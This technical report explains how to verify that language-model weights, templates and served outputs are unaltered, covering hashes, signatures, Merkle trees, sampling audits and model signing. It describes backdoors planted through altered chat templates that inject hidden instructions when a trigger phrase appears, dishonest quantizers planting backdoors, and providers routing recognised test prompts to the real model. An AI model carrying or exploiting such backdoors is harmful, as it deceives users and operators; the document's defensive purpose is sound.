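# Verifying that AI model weights and outputs are unaltered from training to the user

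## What can change between training and the user, and what each kind of check proves

A large language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they are supposed to stay unchanged after that. Engineers then copy the weights, convert them to other formats and load them into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), where serving software uses them to compute responses. Few users have the weight files. Most send a request over a network to a provider, the party that runs the model, and receive text in return. This traffic often passes through a relay, which is a router, gateway or proxy that reads and forwards it.

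Data has integrity if it has not changed, by accident or on purpose, since a stated point. Integrity is harder to establish for a model than for an ordinary download. Some changes between training and the user are legitimate, so a legitimate copy can differ from the original in nearly every byte. The provider is also the party best placed to make a dishonest change, and is usually the only one who can inspect the weights in use.

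### One model, nine places where it can change

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB. The training program writes a final checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights on disk. The developer releases it with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model reads and writes. Someone converts the files to suit the serving software and perhaps quantizes the weights, storing them or computing with them in fewer bits. A server keeps the result on disk, copies it into GPU memory and computes with it. Each pass through the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine picks the next token. The tokens stream as text through a relay to the user's client program.

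| Step | An accident | A deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | The training job crashes during the write and leaves a truncated file | An insider swaps in a version with extra training that plants a hidden behavior |
| Released files | The developer uploads last month's tokenizer with the new weights | An attacker with the publisher's password replaces a file |
| Conversion | A bug in the converter puts two matrices in the wrong order | A provider quantizes the model to save money and keeps the original name |
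| Storage | A failing disk returns wrong bytes | Someone with write access edits the file after its last check |
| GPU memory | A stray bit flip changes one weight | An administrator overwrites weights after loading |
| Computation | A faulty processor returns wrong products | The provider skips some layers of the model |
| Token sampling | An update resets the temperature, the setting for how random the choice is | The operator raises the odds of tokens that name a sponsor's product |
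| Relay | The connection drops and the end of an answer goes missing | The relay sends the request to a cheaper model, or rewrites the answer |
| Client | The program decodes accented characters wrongly | A malicious browser extension edits the text on the page |

Researchers have found some of these changes in practice. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of models sold as online services. It cites a scan of Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset-loading scripts, all of which run code at load time. It also cites a mid-2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 endpoints from nine commercial providers, all serving Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. At 11 endpoints, the distribution of outputs differed from that of Meta's reference weights. The audit does not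 establish which column of the table those 11 belong in, because undisclosed quantization and an honest configuration mistake can both shift a distribution. The evidence is also thin, since only 7 of the 120 studies dealt with whether customers get the model and the bill they contracted for.

A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small add-on set of weights, can change what a model does while the base weights stay the same. A modified tokenizer can alter how dangerous strings reach the model, and a model repository can include code that executes on loading. Checking only the base weight file can therefore miss changes that affect behavior, so verification has to cover everything the serving software reads.

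What counts as "unchanged" also shifts along the way. For a released file on a disk it means identical bytes. Conversion breaks that test on purpose. After conversion, small numerical differences creep in from the hardware, from the low-level GPU programs, and from batching, the practice of computing several users' requests together. Sampling then adds randomness. Zhou and colleagues therefore define integrity for a running service with a tolerance. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for and S the system that actually answers. For every request x in the workload, they require

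D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M\*(x) are the probability distributions over complete responses, D is an agreed measure of distance between distributions, and ε is the allowance for benign numerical differences. (A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens the service really consumed.) Much hangs on ε. If it is too small, honest providers fail, and if it is too large, a quantized substitute passes. Nor can anyone evaluate the condition from a single answer, because one answer is one draw from a distribution.

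### Who must hold what, and who can forge it

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from data to catch accidental errors. The common CRC-32 checksum reduces any file to 32 bits and misses random damage about once in four billion cases. Because the formula is public, the verifier needs only the expected value, but anyone can also forge a match. An attacker edits the file and then adjusts four more bytes until the checksum matches the original.

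A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. It too is short and anyone can recompute it, but finding different data with the same digest is infeasible. The verifier must have the correct digest, and most practical mistakes occur at this step. Suppose a developer posts a model and its SHA-256 digest on the same web page. An attacker who gains write access to that page can upload an altered model and replace the digest with the altered model's own. Every user who checks will then see a match. The check detects the change only if the user got the original digest from a source the attacker could not alter, such as a copy saved before the break-in. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, which describes a Linux feature for hashing read-only files, likewise states that hashing alone detects accidental corruption, but that detecting malicious modification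 requires something more, such as a signature over the digest.

The sender computes a tag, or message authentication code, from the data and a secret key, and the verifier repeats the computation with the same key. *Message Authentication Code algorithm*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody without the key can feasibly compute the tag of a new message, even after seeing the tags of many others. An attacker who controls the web page but lacks the key therefore can't feasibly produce a valid tag for altered data. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a tag can convince the two parties who share the key but not a third party. Suppose a provider tags every response with a key it shares with a customer, and the customer later brings a harmful response to court. The judge can confirm that the tag fits the text, but the provider can argue that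 the customer wrote the text and tagged it.

Signatures remove that symmetry. The signer makes the value with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key but can't use that key to make new ones. The verifier needs the public key and good reason to believe that it belongs to the signer. An attacker can succeed by stealing the private key or by getting the verifier to accept the wrong public key. If the public key is on the same web page as the download, an attacker who controls the page can replace both, as with the digest. A signature also gives the customer in court evidence that holds against the provider, unless the provider can show that someone stole its key. Any change to the file changes its digest, so signing the 32-byte digest protects all 140 GB, and schemes for signing models rely on this.

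A commitment is a published value that fixes data without necessarily revealing it. A provider can publish a digest of its weights while keeping the weights secret. If it later shows the weights to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that they match the digest. If outsiders could guess the data, as with a short system prompt or a choice among five well-known models, a bare digest reveals it, because they can hash every candidate and compare. The usual remedy is for the provider to hash the data together with a long random number and keep that number private until it opens the commitment. The verifier must obtain the commitment before the event in question. Nobody can later open it to different data, but the provider can still commit to the wrong model in the first place or give different commitments to different customers.

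### Checking one block of a 140 GB file

A plain digest of a large file has an awkward property: the verifier must read all of the file before learning anything about any part of it. A Merkle tree, a tree of digests, solves this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, give an exact construction. Cut the data into blocks and hash each one to make the leaves. Then hash digests together in pairs until one remains, the root:

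- leaf = HASH(0x00 ‖ block)
- node = HASH(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

Here ‖ means joining bytes end to end. If the number of leaves is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below that number and the right branch takes the rest.

With four blocks a, b, c and d, the root is the hash of two nodes, one over a and b and the other over c and d. To check block c, a verifier who holds the root needs only two more digests, the leaf of d and the node over a and b, so the server doesn't have to send blocks a, b and d. The verifier computes the node over c and d from block c and the leaf of d, hashes it together with the node over a and b, and compares the result with the root.

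The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 are necessary because, without them, a node's two child digests, joined into 64 bytes, would hash to the same value whether someone presented them as part of the tree or as a block of data. An attacker could then pass off one as the other. To resolve a similar ambiguity, fs-verity hashes the root together with the file's size and the tree's settings. Its digest therefore differs from the ordinary SHA-256 of the same file, so a published value can be checked only by someone who knows the method that produced it.

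Cutting the 140 GB model into 4 KiB blocks (4,096 bytes) gives about 34 million leaves. A binary tree with 25 levels of pairing holds only 33.6 million, so this one needs 26. Checking one block therefore takes at most 26 digests of 32 bytes each, or 832 bytes of proof. The Linux kernel documentation describes a flatter tree, with 128 digests packed into each 4 KiB tree block. For this model, that means four levels above the data and about 1.1 GB of extra storage, roughly 1/127 of the file. A first read has to fetch four tree blocks, or 16 KiB. That is negligible on a local disk, but over a network it means sending about twenty times as much data as the binary proof.

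The tree also allows a check at the moment of use. A server that hashes a file and loads it hours later has verified only what the disk returned during hashing. With fs-verity, the kernel checks data again each time it comes in from the disk, so even malicious disk firmware cannot change the contents unnoticed between the check and the load. fs-verity does not protect data after the kernel passes it on, so it does not cover the copy in GPU memory. It also does not cover a new copy of the file, which starts without a tree.

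These checks don't make the root trustworthy, because anyone can build a valid hash tree over a tampered file. Laurie and colleagues state that a proof is valid if the computed root matches the true root, so the verifier needs a root that the developer has signed or one obtained through a channel that an attacker cannot write to.

### Why checks on every hop are not enough

Each link in the pipeline often has its own check. Disks and memory modules use error-correcting codes, and network connections attach tags to their traffic. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) shows why checking each link separately does not verify the pipeline as a whole.

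"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" lists five threats to a file being moved from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. The disk may return wrong data. The software may make a mistake while copying between buffers. The processor or its memory may have a temporary fault. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the network threat, so the file transfer program still needs a check of its own. In the paper's solution, B writes the file to disk, reads it back, computes a checksum and sends it to A for comparison with the checksum of the original. If the two differ, the program tries again. This one comparison covers all five threats, including bugs in software that the author of the transfer program has never seen.

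"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T., where several local networks passed data through gateways, with a checksum on each hop from one gateway to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but the checksum did not cover data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from its input buffer to its output buffer, and every hop still passed its check. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings. At the same rate, our 140 GB model would arrive with about 140,000 swaps.

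Lower-level checks are still useful because they make transfers faster. On a network that drops one message in a hundred, a file of 1,000 messages arrives complete on the first try about four times in 100,000, so resending the whole file after each failure would be too slow. Saltzer and colleagues accept early checks for this reason, as long as nobody mistakes them for the final check. A digest for each file or block speeds up a model download in the same way, because the receiver can fetch only the damaged piece again.

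The argument applies to a relay in the same way as to the gateway in the M.I.T. story, because encryption protects each connection to the relay but the relay itself holds the response unencrypted. Applying it to the whole model pipeline takes more care, because the two ends don't hold the same data. Weights go in, text comes out, and a conversion in the middle changes every block. The verifier therefore has to divide the route into stretches where data can be compared, and make sure that each stretch begins exactly where the last one ended. If the download is verified but the conversion after it is not, the weights can be altered undetected during the conversion, just as data could be in the gateway's buffer.

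There is a second difference, and I think it is the more serious one to overlook.

The five threats in the 1984 paper are faults, and computer B is assumed to report its checksum honestly. A dishonest provider that knows the right digest can send it back regardless of what it is running. The same paper points out that confirmation that a message reached the other computer is of little use to the sender, who wants to know whether that computer acted on it. Similarly, proof that the right file reached a server doesn't show that the server computes with it. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from the server's own processor, is meant to show that it does.

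### Checking a random sample

A verifier can at least stop the provider from answering with a saved digest by asking for unpredictable parts of the file. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2011) covers the case of a client who stores a file on an untrusted server and keeps only a small piece of verification data. The client picks blocks of the file at random, and the server must prove that it still has them.

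The arithmetic is short. If a share p of the items differs from the original, one random check misses the alteration with probability 1 − p. All of n independent checks miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one altered item is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of items are altered, 299 checks find at least one with 95% probability. The formula doesn't depend on the file's size. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that checking 460 blocks gives a detection probability above 99% in a file of 10,000 blocks, and 460 would also be enough for 34 million blocks. They draw blocks without repetition, which can only improve the odds. With a Merkle root, 299 checks of our model transfer about 1.5 MB instead of 140 GB.

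Small alterations take more checks to detect. If an attacker rewrites a single matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 0.1% of the blocks change, and detecting this with 95% confidence takes about 3,100 checks. If the attacker changes a single block, 299 checks find it about once in 114,000 attempts, so hashing the whole file is more sensible. Ateniese and colleagues add error-correcting codes that let the owner repair small damage the checks missed. This works for an archive but does little for a user whose provider deliberately computes with altered weights.

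The formula also assumes that the other side cannot tell which items the verifier will check. A server that can predict which blocks will be checked needs to keep only those intact. Similarly, a provider that recognizes test prompts can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, so no number of clean results shows that users are getting the real model. The verifier should therefore choose items at random after the provider has committed to its data, and make test requests look like ordinary traffic. The formula also assumes that a check always detects an altered item when it examines one. This is true for blocks and digests, but a test on outputs that detects alterations only half the time needs 598 checks instead of 299.

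### Three questions to ask of any check

The reference may be the digest of the final checkpoint, of the released files or of a converted copy. These digests differ, even though people casually call all three the same model. A reference that covers the weights but omits the tokenizer or an adapter does not cover the whole model.

The value of checking a file against a digest depends on where the verifier got the digest. One from the page that hosts the file adds protection against damaged downloads and little else. Even with a public log, a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different clients, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. Customers of closed models often have no reference to compare against. According to Zhou and colleagues, statistical tests can then only compare a service with its own earlier outputs, which reveals drift but not whether the model was originally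 the promised one. They also examined ten cryptographic and hardware defenses against a dishonest provider, and a customer can't adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation.

A file can pass a signature or digest check and still be the wrong file or contain a hidden behavior. The signature check built into fs-verity confirms that a trusted key signed a file, but it doesn't prevent someone from swapping two signed files, so an old model with a known flaw can pass under the new model's name. A match also shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the reference. If an insider planted a hidden behavior in the checkpoint before the developer computed its digest, the compromised checkpoint will pass every later check against that digest.

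## Signing the weights after training and verifying them at delivery

A published digest helps only if the verifier got it from somewhere the attacker couldn't write to. A developer can meet that condition by signing a list of the model's files and their digests after training. Anyone who gets a copy from a hub (a site that hosts models), a mirror or a cloud storage bucket can check it against that list without trusting the site that served it.

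### The procedure

1. Freeze the files. The developer stops every job that writes to the release directory and puts the final weights, tokenizer, configuration and code there. If someone corrects a typo in a configuration file after this point, verification will fail.
2. Hash each file. Our 140 GB model might have 30 weight files and a dozen small ones, each with its own SHA-256 digest.
3. Build the manifest, which lists the path and digest of every file. The signing program writes the list in one fixed form, so that the same list always gives the same bytes.
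4. Sign the manifest.
5. Publish the signature as a separate file next to the model. The model files themselves don't change.
6. Verify the delivered copy before any program parses or loads it. The receiver checks who signed, checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk, compares every digest and looks for files that the manifest doesn't list. Some model files run code as they load, so a check after loading comes too late.

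*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication is also worthwhile. CoSAI recommends that the receiver verify the signature right after downloading the model, and ideally again just before loading the weights from disk into memory. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) adds two more occasions for verification: when someone uploads the model to a hub, and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model.

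### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a signature format that works with any type of model file. An OMS signature is one file with three layers. The innermost layer is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. The middle layer is an envelope that joins the manifest to its signature. The outer layer, called a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate chain or a public key. A public key in the bundle does not by itself prove who signed the model, because an attacker can include their own.

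One signature covers the whole manifest. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. The manifest still keeps a separate digest for each file. According to CoSAI, this lets a program hash many files at once and lets a user who needs only one of several formats in a repository verify just that format. The user then has to make sure the serving software reads only the verified files.

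### Whose key signed it

OMS does not prescribe one kind of key.

| Key choice | What the signer must protect | What the verifier must hold | How an attacker gets a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key pair | A private key, often for years | The developer's public key | Steals the private key |
| Certificate | A private key, which a certificate authority has linked to a name | The authority's root certificate and the expected name | Steals the key, or gets the authority to certify the wrong party |
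| Sigstore | An account or an automated training job | Sigstore's own root keys, the expected identity and the service that vouches for it | Takes over the account or the job |

A long-lived key pair is the simplest option to set up and needs no outside service. But a thief who copies the private key can sign altered models until verifiers stop accepting it, and revoking a key takes separate work. Certificates let a company replace its keys without sending every customer a new one, but customers must trust whoever issues the certificates.

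Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model this way. The training job proves its identity with a token from a sign-in service, using a protocol called OpenID Connect. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid only long enough to sign one model. The job signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to delete from. The developer publishes the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry. Users can still verify the signature years after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the job signed the model while the certificate was valid.

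The log makes a thief's signatures visible to anyone who checks it, but it doesn't stop the thief from signing. The manual for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, instructs developers to monitor the log for their own identity, since an entry they can't explain means someone else is signing as them. A company that doesn't want the names of its staff or unreleased projects in a public log can run a private Sigstore instance, but outsiders then can't watch for unexpected signatures.

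### Why a valid signature is not enough

An attacker can open an ordinary e-mail account, alter a model and sign it through Sigstore under that address. The certificate and log entry will be genuine and every digest will match, so a verifier that checks only that the signature is valid will accept the model.

The verifier has to specify in advance whose signature it will accept. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for checking its Granite models, gives a command that names both the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own sign-in service. The command needs both because a different sign-in service could confirm the same address for someone else. In CoSAI's procedure, the receiver checks the signer's identity against its own policy before verifying the files.

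Other key types need the same care. Maruseac and colleagues' example command for certificates specifies only a root certificate. If that root belongs to a company that issues certificates to a thousand employees, the command as shown doesn't distinguish the few allowed to release models from the rest. A separate root for model signing would fix this.

The expected identity has the same weakness as a digest on a download page, because an attacker who controls the model's page on a hub can change the identity along with the files. IBM publishes its instructions on its own website. An organization that downloads models regularly should get the identity once from a source like that and save it in its deployment settings, rather than copy it from each model page.

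CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model on the way. This is true if users verify everything they load against the right identity. But a hub can still pass off an older signed release as the current one, because the signature establishes who released the model but not which release it is. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes an additional check that identifies the release. The operator writes the digest of the expected manifest into the deployment settings, and the download fails if the digest doesn't match.

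### Files that change the model without changing the weights

The manifest has to cover the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration, the chat template and any code in the repository. The configuration sets the model's structure and often the default sampling settings. The chat template is probably the easiest of these to overlook.

On every request, a small program called the chat template combines the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the single sequence of tokens that a chat model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats a released model as a pair of weights and template, and describes an attacker who publishes the original weights with an altered template. The altered template produces the same sequence as the original unless the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. It then places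 an extra instruction ahead of everything the operator wrote, and the model follows it as it would follow the operator.

Fogel and colleagues tested this attack on eighteen models and four serving programs. When the phrase appeared, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it they measured no loss, so the altered model would pass an ordinary quality test. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can run to hundreds. Filters that inspect the user's message miss the inserted text because the user never typed it. The automated security scans on Hugging Face also missed the change. Such scans mostly look for files that run unsafe code during loading, and the altered templates used only ordinary features of the template language. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack and reports tests on six open and three closed models.

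*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines whether signing stops a related attack on templates. When the developer signs only the weights, the attack works and the signature check still passes. Signing the weights, code and metadata together stops the attack, provided the operator verifies them all when the model runs. The paper adds that open hubs rarely work this way, because people treat templates and configuration files as editable. An operator who has a good reason to change a template can sign the edited package under its own name, so that later checks can verify the package against that signature.

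GGUF, a common format for quantized models, stores the template and the weights in a single file. A digest covers both only if it is computed over the whole file rather than just the weights. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of quantized models on Hugging Face, and that community members produce many of these files. The original developer's signature doesn't cover community-made files, a problem discussed in the next section.

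Verification can also miss an added file, such as a Python file, if the program checks only the files listed in the manifest. CoSAI advises hubs to reject packages that contain unlisted files, and receivers should do the same. IBM's command skips two items that the version-control program Git creates. Changes to skipped items go unchecked, so the list of exceptions should be short and contain nothing that the serving software reads.

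### Hashing large models fast enough

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up the hashing of a single file. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL (1.6 billion weights, 8.6 GB) took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At that rate, our 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. The delay is tolerable once per release, but less so each time a server starts.

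Two methods reduce the delay from hashing without special hardware. The separate digests in the manifest let a machine hash several files at once on different processor cores. A server can also hash data as it arrives. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas reading everything again after the download added up to 53%. In his tests a 140 GB download took 40.7 minutes, so hashing during the download would add less than about two and a half seconds. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check when a model is delivered over a network.

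Sentry is designed for servers that check weights each time they load them, including servers that send data directly from storage to the GPU, bypassing the CPU. It builds a Merkle tree over the weights in GPU memory, with each GPU thread hashing one 8,192-byte block. A model's layers are scattered in GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi compared several ways of reading them. Copying all the layers into one continuous area doubles the memory needed. The better design leaves them in place and gives each thread a table with the address of its block, which used only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

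On a workstation GPU, the in-place design was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a CPU. The highest figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. The speedups with SHA-256 were smaller, 1.1 to 30 times across the designs and models, because current CPUs have special instructions for it. On an A100, a data-center GPU, the in-place design with SHA-256 reached 52 times the CPU speed for GPT2-XL.

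Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds the digests of the blocks together instead of pairing them. When one block changes, Sentry subtracts the block's old digest and adds the new one. Addition gives the same total in any order, so Sentry includes each block's position in its digest to keep an attacker from rearranging blocks without changing the total.

These results don't carry over directly to a 140 GB model. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and the workstation GPU has 48 GB of memory, so a 140 GB model would have to be split across several cards. As with fs-verity, the developer also has to publish a digest made with the same tree. Sentry's model check hashes only the weight tensors, so the template and tokenizer still need their ordinary file digests.

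In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe a program that checks models too large for GPU memory. It loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each, then builds a Merkle tree from the chunk digests and compares its root with the expected value. They state that the time to check a typical 100 GB model drops from minutes to seconds, but their CPU figures make the size of that gain doubtful. They estimate that a CPU needs 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB, but elsewhere they say that checking 100 GB on a CPU takes several minutes. Sentry's measurements are a firmer basis for planning.

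The sample loading code in the Intel paper also contains two mistakes. If the caller supplies no keys, the code computes a digest but marks the file as verified without comparing the digest to anything. It also reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so it does not detect a change made between the two reads.

### Who signs and who checks

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog, its model hub, since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on quantized models, also reports that all NVIDIA-published models there carry OMS signatures. IBM signs its Granite models but labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups. For other developers, a user should look for a signature file next to the model and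 a statement of the signer's identity on the developer's own site, because the signature is of little use without that statement.

The announcement of version 1.0 of Sigstore's signing tool suggested that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could verify signatures at upload and sign models that arrive without one. A hub's signature at upload would protect the file from then on, but would show only what the hub received, which may differ from what the developer made.

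Weights are less often verified by default than signed. IBM's users have to install a tool and run the verification command themselves. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the serving platform KServe, wrote in July 2026 that checking signatures on the serving side was still manual. KServe runs on Kubernetes, a system that starts programs across many servers. Kubernetes can check a program's signature before starting it, but KServe often downloads the weights after that check. If an attacker has taken over the storage bucket, the server still starts normally and serves whatever weights it downloaded. Kliukovkin proposed making KServe's downloader check digests and signatures, and the project was still reviewing the proposal at the time of his paper.

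Operators who don't want to wait have two options. One is Sigstore's Kubernetes add-on, introduced in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, which verifies a model before the serving program starts, but only for services an administrator has marked. The other is to package the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for programs, and refer to it by digest. Existing signature checks can then cover the model too, with some custom configuration. In Kliukovkin's tests, the first delivery of such an image took up to twice as long as a plain download, but a server that already had a copy could start another instance of a 140 GB model in 11.7 seconds.

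### When the signed model is already bad

Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. A signature made after such sabotage certifies the sabotaged weights. The same is true of honest mistakes, such as training on corrupted data. In describing model signing, Google (2025) says that users can trust the signed model on the condition that nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it.

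Signing at the end of training shortens the time in which an insider can act unnoticed, but it can't detect problems introduced during training. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the supply chain of open models, lists both kinds of risk. An attacker may replace a finished model with a malicious one, which a signature can expose. A developer may also train a model with vulnerable software or on poisoned data, in which case the signature is valid even though the model is unsafe.

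For the second kind, CoSAI recommends signed claims about the model's origin, such as the process and data that produced it, and about its properties, such as a test score. An auditor who later learns that a dataset was poisoned could use these claims to find every model trained on it. But the signature shows only who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. If a developer signs a false statement about its training data, the signature will still verify. CoSAI says users who discover the falsehood can stop trusting that signer.

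## Checking weights that have been converted or quantized

Many people never run the files that the developer signed. Someone who wants to run our 70-billion-weight model on a desktop computer would probably download a 4-bit GGUF version, which takes up about 40 GB instead of 140 GB. A third party usually made that version, so the developer's signed manifest can't be used to check it.

### Which conversions break the digest

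A file's digest can stop matching even when no weight has changed. For example, splitting 30 weight files into 60 smaller ones (resharding) gives every file a new digest. The right check depends on what the conversion does to the numbers in each tensor (a named array of weights).

| Conversion | Effect on the numbers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Resharding | None | Hash each tensor separately and compare |
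| New file format at the same precision | Usually none, though some may change places | Restore the order, then compare tensors |
| 16-bit to 32-bit numbers | None, since every 16-bit value fits exactly | Convert back and compare |
| Quantization | Rounds them, which nobody can undo | Repeat the conversion |
| Merging an adapter | Shifts them, then rounds them | Repeat the merge |

A common type of adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix W that it modifies. Merging replaces W with

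W′ = W + s·B·A

where s is a fixed scale. Rounding W′ to 16 bits loses information, so subtracting s·B·A again doesn't reliably give back W. An operator can avoid the problem by loading the adapter as a separate file. The base files then stay as the developer signed them, and only the adapter needs a signature of its own.

### What a signature on the converted file proves

Whoever quantized the model can sign the result, which proves who made the file but not that it was faithfully derived from the developer's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 study by Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai, points out that a dishonest quantizer can plant a backdoor and still sign the file validly. The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't help, because nothing connects the quantized file to them.

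Naming a source model doesn't prove that a converted or quantized model came from it. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's field for a model's base is optional, unverified and often empty. The paper also describes Reflection-70B, which its makers marketed in September 2024 as a breakthrough version of an existing model. Users who compared the weights found that they didn't support the claims.

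When there is no record, a verifier can look for statistical traces of ancestry in the weights. *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 MB of sampled weights from a 7-billion-parameter model, and cites at least ten papers on traces that survive changes such as merging or quantization. These methods can expose a false claim about a model's parent, but they can't show that a conversion was honest, because a backdoored copy still descends from the original model.

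### Repeating the conversion

A verifier can run the conversion again and compare the result with the published file. This is called re-derivation. It follows the practice of reproducible builds, in which independent parties recompile a program from its source code and check that they get the same bytes. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass that test. Liu and Tsai describe a quantized file Q as the output of a function:

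Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the source weights.
- θ is the recipe, meaning the number format chosen for each tensor.
- C is the calibration data. GGUF files often use an importance matrix, a file of statistics that someone computes by running the model on sample text. It shows the quantizer which weights need the most accurate rounding.
- M is everything that isn't weights, such as the tokenizer and the chat template.
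- E is the environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it and its settings, and the type of processor.

The person doing the conversion records all five in a signed manifest and publishes any inputs that aren't already public. A rebuilder downloads the inputs, checks them against the manifest, and checks the weights against the developer's signature. The rebuilder sets up the same environment, repeats the conversion and compares digests. If the recorded conversion can produce only one result, a mismatch proves that the published file didn't come from it.

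Few users will repeat the conversion themselves. Checking the 40 GB file this way means downloading 140 GB of source weights, and anyone who has converted those no longer needs the file they were checking. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that independent rebuilders publish signed results in a public log, where users would look up the digest of their file. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad file, but users still have to know which rebuilders to believe.

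### What publishers disclose

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They read only the first 8 to 16 MB of one representative file from each, where GGUF files store their metadata. Then they checked whether an outsider could get the source weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the program version and the build environment.

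None of the 198 passed. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148, counting those where only the named base model was public, and for 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision GGUF file. All 198 lacked a record of the build environment. GGUF metadata has no standard field for one, so the search also covered the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each repository. Nineteen cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program that most people use to make and run GGUF files, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. No card gave the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting described below.

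The zero means that no publisher wrote down enough for a stranger to follow. A verifier can still reproduce some of the files by guessing a likely environment and checking whether the digest matches. The researchers did this successfully for at least three of the 198.

### How a compiler changes the weights

A compiler can affect a model's weights by changing how calculations are rounded. Many processors can compute a·b + c in one fused step and round once at the end. Without fusing, the processor rounds a·b first and then rounds again after adding c. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, it gets 0.0001 with fusing, but 0 without it because it rounds the exact product, 1.0201, to 1.02 before subtracting.

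A compiler may fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which is called floating-point contraction. In most programs the rounding difference is too small to notice, but a quantizer can amplify it. The common 4-bit GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks and store a 4-bit code for each weight and a scale for each block. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight (some formats also add an offset). To find a good scale, the quantizer tries several candidates and keeps the one with the smallest total error. When two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps. The file then contains a different scale, and often different codes, for that block.

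Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an x86 machine, the type found in most PCs and servers, and on an arm64 machine, an Apple M4. Each machine produced identical bytes on every repeated run, but three of the four formats differed between the machines. The fourth, an 8-bit format called Q8_0 that doesn't search for a scale, matched. Turning off contraction in the compiler made all four formats match.

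The setting doesn't seem to reduce quality. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference within the measurement error. The test covered one model and one format. The proposal that first reported the problem, and suggested making the setting standard in llama.cpp, was still open in September 2026.

### Rebuilding published files

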